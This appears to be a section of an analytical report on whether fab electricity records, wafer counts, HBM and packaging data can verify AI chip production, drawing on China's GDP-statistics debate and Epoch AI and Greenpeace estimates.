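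### Checking China's growth figures

The closest precedent for testing a declared output is the long argument over China's economic statistics. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told the American ambassador that he judged the economy of Liaoning province by its electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. According to the diplomatic cable quoted in *Juking the Stats*, he trusted the rail and loan figures because rail customers paid by weight and borrowers paid interest. Utility meters are fairly trustworthy for the same reason, since their readings determine what customers pay.

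Economists have tried this kind of check on China's official growth figures for the late 1990s. Official growth was 7.8% in 1998, but energy use, freight and the output of individual products were growing far more slowly, and some researchers concluded that the official figures were false. Holz (2014), in *The quality of China's GDP statistics*, found this evidence unconvincing. The energy data covered only part of the economy, mainly enterprises that reported directly to the statistics authorities, and the government changed the definition of that group in 1998. Recorded energy use could therefore fall simply because the data covered fewer enterprises. Similarly, a change in what a fab's meter covers could produce a false alarm.

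Holz also discusses a 2012 report that local officials had forced power-plant managers to hide how much the economy was slowing. A Western expert on Chinese energy data thought this was hardly feasible at the five largest generating companies, which produced half the country's electricity. Smaller producers might have managed it, but their figures would eventually have had to match fuel and financial accounts.

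In a more careful test, Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel (2013, *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*) combined electricity production, rail freight and loans into one index and measured how it had moved with official GDP from 2000 to late 2009. They used that relationship to predict growth through 2012, when some observers suspected that the slowdown was worse than the government admitted. The index predicted slightly lower growth than the official figure for the third quarter of 2012 and higher growth for the fourth. They judged that neither error was statistically large and found no sign of unusual exaggeration in the official figures.

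They acknowledge that the test can't detect exaggeration that lasted throughout the period, because it would already be part of the measured relationship. A fab owner who always declares 80% of output would escape detection for the same reason.

The relationship between electricity and output can also change without false reporting. To explain why economic growth and electricity consumption in China diverged in 2008, Ge, Ye and colleagues (2017) studied Anhui province and took account of its mix of industries and its heating degree days, a measure of cold weather. An analyst studying a fab would likewise have to allow for changes in products and weather.

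All the figures in the index came from Chinese authorities, so Fernald and colleagues also compared official growth with trade data from other countries. The predictions based on trade data were sometimes well off, but they roughly matched the slowdown from 2011 to 2012. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) later used other countries' exports to China as an independent measure of China's economy from 2000 to 2014. Inspectors could do something similar for a fab by checking what foreign suppliers had sold it. Every finished wafer starts as a blank one, so sales of blank wafers would give a more direct count than electricity use. However, a fab that also bought from domestic suppliers could have made more wafers than the foreign sales suggest.

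## How far consumption can tell AI chips from other chips

Even an exact count of a fab's wafers would not show how many of them carried AI accelerators. Wafers of accelerators and phone processors made on the same process node differ mainly in the mask patterns, which do not affect consumption. They go through nearly the same machines in nearly the same order, so they use nearly the same amount of electricity and water.

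### What differs between the products

Chip designers have to fit their designs to a process the fab already runs. The fab deposits, etches and rinses much the same materials for every customer on that process.

Die size affects a wafer's electricity use less than one might expect. Lithography machines print a wafer in a grid of exposures, each up to 26 by 33 mm. One exposure can hold a single large accelerator die or several phone processors, so the wafer needs about the same number of exposures either way. Large dies fail more often, but the fab has already used the electricity to make them by the time it tests them.

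Engineers who model chip production usually treat electricity use as a property of the manufacturing process. *ECO-CHIP* (2023), a model of the carbon footprint of chips, sets the energy per unit area by process. *Cradle-to-gate Life Cycle Assessment of CMOS Logic* (Gallagher, Rolin and Ragnarsson, 2023) also works by node, from 28 nm to a future node called A14. This doesn't prove that all products on a node take the same amount of electricity to make, but there seem to be no published measurements showing a difference.

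The number of wiring layers is the most likely source of any difference in electricity use per wafer between AI chips and other chips. *3D-Carbon* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) accounts for wiring by giving dies with fewer metal layers a smaller carbon footprint. An accelerator may need more wiring than a phone processor, and each extra metal layer usually takes two masks, one for the lines and one for the connections to the layer below. If a phone wafer has 80 mask layers and an accelerator wafer has two more metal layers, the accelerator wafer has 84 mask layers and takes about 5% more electricity. That estimate may be too high, because the extra layers would probably be coarse ones that need less processing than average.

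Versions of a node can also differ. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), TSMC's second 3 nm process, N3E, has far fewer EUV layers than its first. If EUV machines use 11% of a fab's electricity, as TechInsights estimates, cutting a quarter of the EUV exposures would save less than 3% of the fab's electricity, not counting the other steps that go with each layer. In any case, N3E has customers for both phone and AI chips. Later nodes may not separate phone chips from AI chips any better. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects A14 to suit both mobile and high-performance chips from the start, according to MacRumors' *Rise of AI Is Corroding Apple's Influence Over TSMC* (2026).

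A 5% difference is small compared with other variation in electricity use. Fabs in Pillai's data typically used 20–25% more or less electricity than his curve predicted, and TSMC's 5 nm process used about 44% less electricity per layer in its sixth year than in its first.

### Solving for the AI share

If an analyst knows the total number of wafers, W, the share that carried accelerators is:

a = (E ÷ W − e_P) ÷ (e_A − e_P)

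Here e_P and e_A are the electricity needed for a phone wafer and an accelerator wafer. Suppose they are 2,000 and 2,100 kWh, and the fab made exactly 100,000 wafers. It would use 200 GWh if it made only phone processors and 210 GWh if it made only accelerators. To find the accelerator share to within 10 percentage points, the analyst would have to predict the fab's electricity use per wafer to within 10 kWh, or 0.5%. An unexplained difference of 5% would be as large as the entire gap between making no accelerators and making only accelerators.

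AI chips would be even harder to tell from other chips in a real fab. If 70% of the fab's electricity use is base load, the extra layers affect only the other 30%, and switching the whole fab from phone chips to accelerators would raise its consumption by about 1.5%. TSMC reports new electricity savings twice that large in a year.

This calculation also requires a wafer count, W, from a source other than the electricity record. An analyst who estimated W from that record can't use the same record again to find the mix.

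### AI's share of advanced wafers

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 10% of the wafers made at 3 and 5 nm in 2025, up from about 7% in 2024. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the 2025 share at about 12%. It is higher partly because it assumes that fabs finish the accelerator dies 16 weeks before the chips ship, rather than 10, and so compares them with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers. Both estimates imply roughly 400,000 accelerator wafers.

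The figures depend on chip sales that Epoch AI mostly infers from revenue, and on yields that companies don't publish. Such chip counts can change a lot. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after it began using Amazon's own disclosures, according to its *Changelog*.

The total number of wafers is easier to estimate. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up to include other manufacturers. Its figures add up to about 3.8 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm worldwide in 2025. SemiAnalysis's total for TSMC's 3 nm wafers alone is only 7% lower than Epoch AI's total for the same wafers.

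An analyst who knew the total of 3.8 million wafers but nothing about the customers could conclude only that accelerators used between none and all of them. The upper limit would have been about ten times too high. Cold War analysts had the same problem with enrichment plants that could supply either reactors or weapons.

AI's share of output changes quickly, so past shares are a poor guide to later ones. In March 2026 Chiam and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output that year and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the processors and networking chips that go with accelerators, and leave out 5 nm, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But an analyst who applied the 2025 share to a 3 nm fab in 2026 would probably have missed most of its AI production.

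These shifts can happen while the fab stays full. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3 nm capacity was still short in the third quarter of 2026 and that Amazon's chip unit had recently gained a larger allocation. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 25% of the year's 437,000 phone wafers to AI chips would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more Google TPU v7 chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. The fab would process the same number of wafers and use almost the same amount of electricity.

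### Why the forward calculation can't run backwards

Estimating electricity use from AI chip output is much easier than the reverse. Greenpeace East Asia's *Chipping Point* (W., J. and colleagues, 2025) estimates that making AI chips took 218 GWh in 2023 and 984 GWh in 2024. The estimate covers Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs and AMD's MI300X, but not the chips Google designs for itself.

To estimate the electricity used to make H100s in 2023, Greenpeace assumes that Nvidia shipped 600,000 of them. A wafer holds 57 H100 dies, of which about 26 work at an assumed yield of 46.4%. With a 1% loss in packaging, 600,000 chips require 22,915 wafers. Each H100 also has five stacks of HBM, each with eight memory dies on a base die, which adds 71,620 wafers. Multiplying by the electricity per wafer gives 46.5 GWh for the GPU dies and 74.1 GWh for the memory, which together come to about 200 kWh per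 finished chip.

The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions about chips and yields. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%. At a 70% yield, Nvidia would have needed a third fewer GPU wafers. The 2024 figure also includes 1.3 million H200s. Greenpeace got that number by subtracting the other chips from packaging capacity and assuming H200s filled the rest, so any error in the capacity or the other counts carries over into the H200 figure.

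The 984 GWh for AI chips in 2024 is about 0.7% of the 145,595 GWh that the 29 manufacturers in interface's dataset used that year. The larger figure includes fuels, so AI's share of electricity alone would be somewhat higher. If companies had made twice as many AI chips and the same number of other chips, the total would have risen by less than 1%.

Meters record only a site's total electricity use, and many combinations of products could add up to that total. If the electricity used to make AI chips were known, an analyst could divide it by about 200 kWh per chip to estimate how many were made. Greenpeace's figure of 984 GWh can't be used this way because Greenpeace calculated it from the chip count, so dividing it would only return that count. Greenpeace itself notes that it is usually unclear how much of a fab's capacity goes to AI.

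AI's share is much larger within a single leading-edge fab. TSMC's main site for 5 nm is Fab 18 in Tainan. Nvidia's GPUs used about 155,000 5 nm wafers in 2024, which took 314 GWh of electricity to make, based on Greenpeace's figures. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 1.5 million 5 nm wafers that year, so Nvidia's GPUs accounted for about 10% of them.

If the fabs had made twice as many of those GPU wafers without cutting other production, they would have processed 10% more wafers and used about 3% more electricity, assuming a 70% base load. An extra 155,000 phone wafers would have had about the same effect. If the extra GPU wafers had replaced phone wafers, consumption would hardly have changed.

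### Memory

HBM looks more promising because nearly all of it goes into AI chips. The four American designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 90% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory also accounts for 62% of the electricity in Greenpeace's 2024 estimate. An analyst who could separate HBM from ordinary DRAM could use the amount of HBM to estimate the maximum number of accelerators built with it.

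HBM and ordinary DRAM share most of their processing. For HBM, the manufacturer also etches holes through the dies and fills them with metal, thins the wafers, and stacks the dies. Greenpeace assigns all DRAM the same electricity per wafer, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much the extra steps add. Zhao and colleagues use 0.9 to 2.75 kWh per square centimetre for bonding stacked dies. Greenpeace's figure for making the memory wafer is 1.465 kWh per square centimetre, so stacking could add about 60% to 190% to that.

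That would be a far larger difference than the one between accelerators and phone processors. But the range is for stacked chips in general and doesn't come from measurements of an HBM line. The manufacturer may also stack the dies in another building, and then the DRAM fab's meter would not record most of the difference.

Comparing electricity use with the amount of memory sold might work better. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. A fab that moved 30% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM would therefore make 20% fewer bits with roughly the same electricity or slightly more. An analyst would have to rule out other causes of fewer bits per kilowatt-hour, such as idle capacity or poor yields.

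HBM should need more water too, since thinning and the extra etching both involve rinsing, but there seems to be no published figure for how much. The gases a fab uses might be more informative. interface suggests demand for HBM may be behind a renewed rise in chip makers' direct emissions, which come mostly from gases used to etch wafers and clean the machines.

Telling AI chips from other chips is harder at sites that make both. SK Hynix has converted part of an existing DRAM fab in South Korea to HBM. In China, the memory maker YMTC plans to devote half of a new fab in Wuhan to DRAM for HBM in 2027, according to *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026).

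### Packaging

Most advanced accelerators use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which places the accelerator die and its HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The four American designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, so a plant used only for CoWoS handles almost entirely AI chips.

A packaging plant on its own site would normally have its own electricity meter. One that shares a campus with fabs, as TSMC's does in Hsinchu, may need submeters. Even with a separate meter, the analyst would need to know how much electricity each package uses, and published estimates differ widely. For one AMD server processor, Zhao and colleagues attribute 3.47 kg of carbon dioxide to packaging, while an earlier model uses a fixed 0.15 kg.

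Chip designers can also move packaging to other companies. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s it planned to sell in China. An analyst who looked only at TSMC's packaging plants would have missed those chips. Counting the finished packages at every plant would be simpler and more accurate than estimating their number from electricity use.

### Where consumption does narrow the answer

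Electricity use per wafer differs much more between nodes than between products. In the table that Greenpeace uses, a 28 nm wafer takes about 670 kWh and a 5 nm wafer about 2,030 kWh. Inspectors counting advanced AI chips could exclude fabs that can make only older nodes, and use their electricity records to check that nobody has upgraded the fabs.

For example, a 28 nm fab that makes 300,000 wafers a year should use about 200 GWh. If it secretly made a third of those wafers at 5 nm, it would use about 340 GWh, which inspectors would probably notice. If it made only a tenth of them at 5 nm, it would use about 240 GWh. That is 20% more than expected, but similar fabs usually differ by at least that much, so inspectors would need the same fab's earlier records to detect the 5 nm production.

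A fab can change the node it produces. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reports that TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is also moving some steps for its 3 nm wafers to other fabs. Part of the electricity used to make an advanced wafer may therefore be recorded at an older fab.

If a fab makes only accelerators, there is no uncertainty about the mix, although the electricity record can't show that the fab makes only one product. In the earlier example with two years of known output, the estimate for a third year was 316,000 to 365,000 wafers. At 26 working dies per wafer, that is about 8.3 to 9.6 million dies. But if the yield could be as high as 85%, the top of the range rises to almost 18 million, so a better yield figure would help an analyst more than a better electricity record.

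Consumption can also disprove an exaggerated claim about output. Suppose someone alleges that a 5 nm fab secretly made 2 million single-die accelerators in a year. Even with a yield of 85% and only 1,100 kWh per wafer, the fab would have needed about 41,000 wafers and 45 GWh. If a complete record shows that the whole site used 30 GWh, the allegation is false. This holds whatever else the fab made, because other products would only have left less electricity for accelerators.

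### Phone processors and AI chips in one Chinese fab

The hardest case, SMIC, may also be the most important. It reportedly makes both phone processors and AI chips for Huawei on its 7 nm-class process. Epoch AI's component data doesn't cover Huawei or the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon, so it has no Chinese equivalent of the 10–12% share.

A hypothetical Chinese fab makes 240,000 wafers a year on such a process, using 1,500 kWh for each. Its owner declares that all the wafers are for phone processors but uses 24,000 of them for accelerators. At 26 working dies per wafer, that gives 624,000 accelerator dies. If an accelerator wafer takes 5% more electricity, the fab's annual use rises by 0.5%, from 360 GWh to 361.8 GWh. No inspector could distinguish that increase from the effect of a slightly warmer summer or a few new vacuum pumps.

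Phone sales would be more useful. Greenpeace's yield calculation gives about 423 working dies per wafer for a die of 1.2 square centimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor. If the fab's customers sold 40 million phones with these processors, they needed at least 95,000 wafers, which leaves no more than 145,000 for accelerators and everything else. If the yield were lower, the phones would have needed more wafers and the limit on the rest would fall. The 145,000 limit could be too low if some of the phones used processors made in an earlier year.

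HBM supply also limits AI chip output, although Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this would be enough for up to 1.75 million chips. Samsung's fabs used the electricity to make those stacks, so records from Chinese memory fabs would not reveal them.

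### Evidence that would settle the mix

Every chip design needs its own set of masks. The number of masks doesn't show how many chips a fab made, because one set can print thousands of wafers. But lithography machines normally log which mask they used on each wafer, and the fab's production software tracks every batch by product. With access to those records, inspectors could count accelerator wafers directly.

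Packaging and test records would then show how many of the dies worked and received HBM, which would also remove the uncertainty about yield. An owner who wanted to hide accelerators would have to falsify both sets of records or keep some batches out of them. Inspectors could check the electricity record for missing batches, since the fab would have used power for those wafers too, but only a large omission would stand out.
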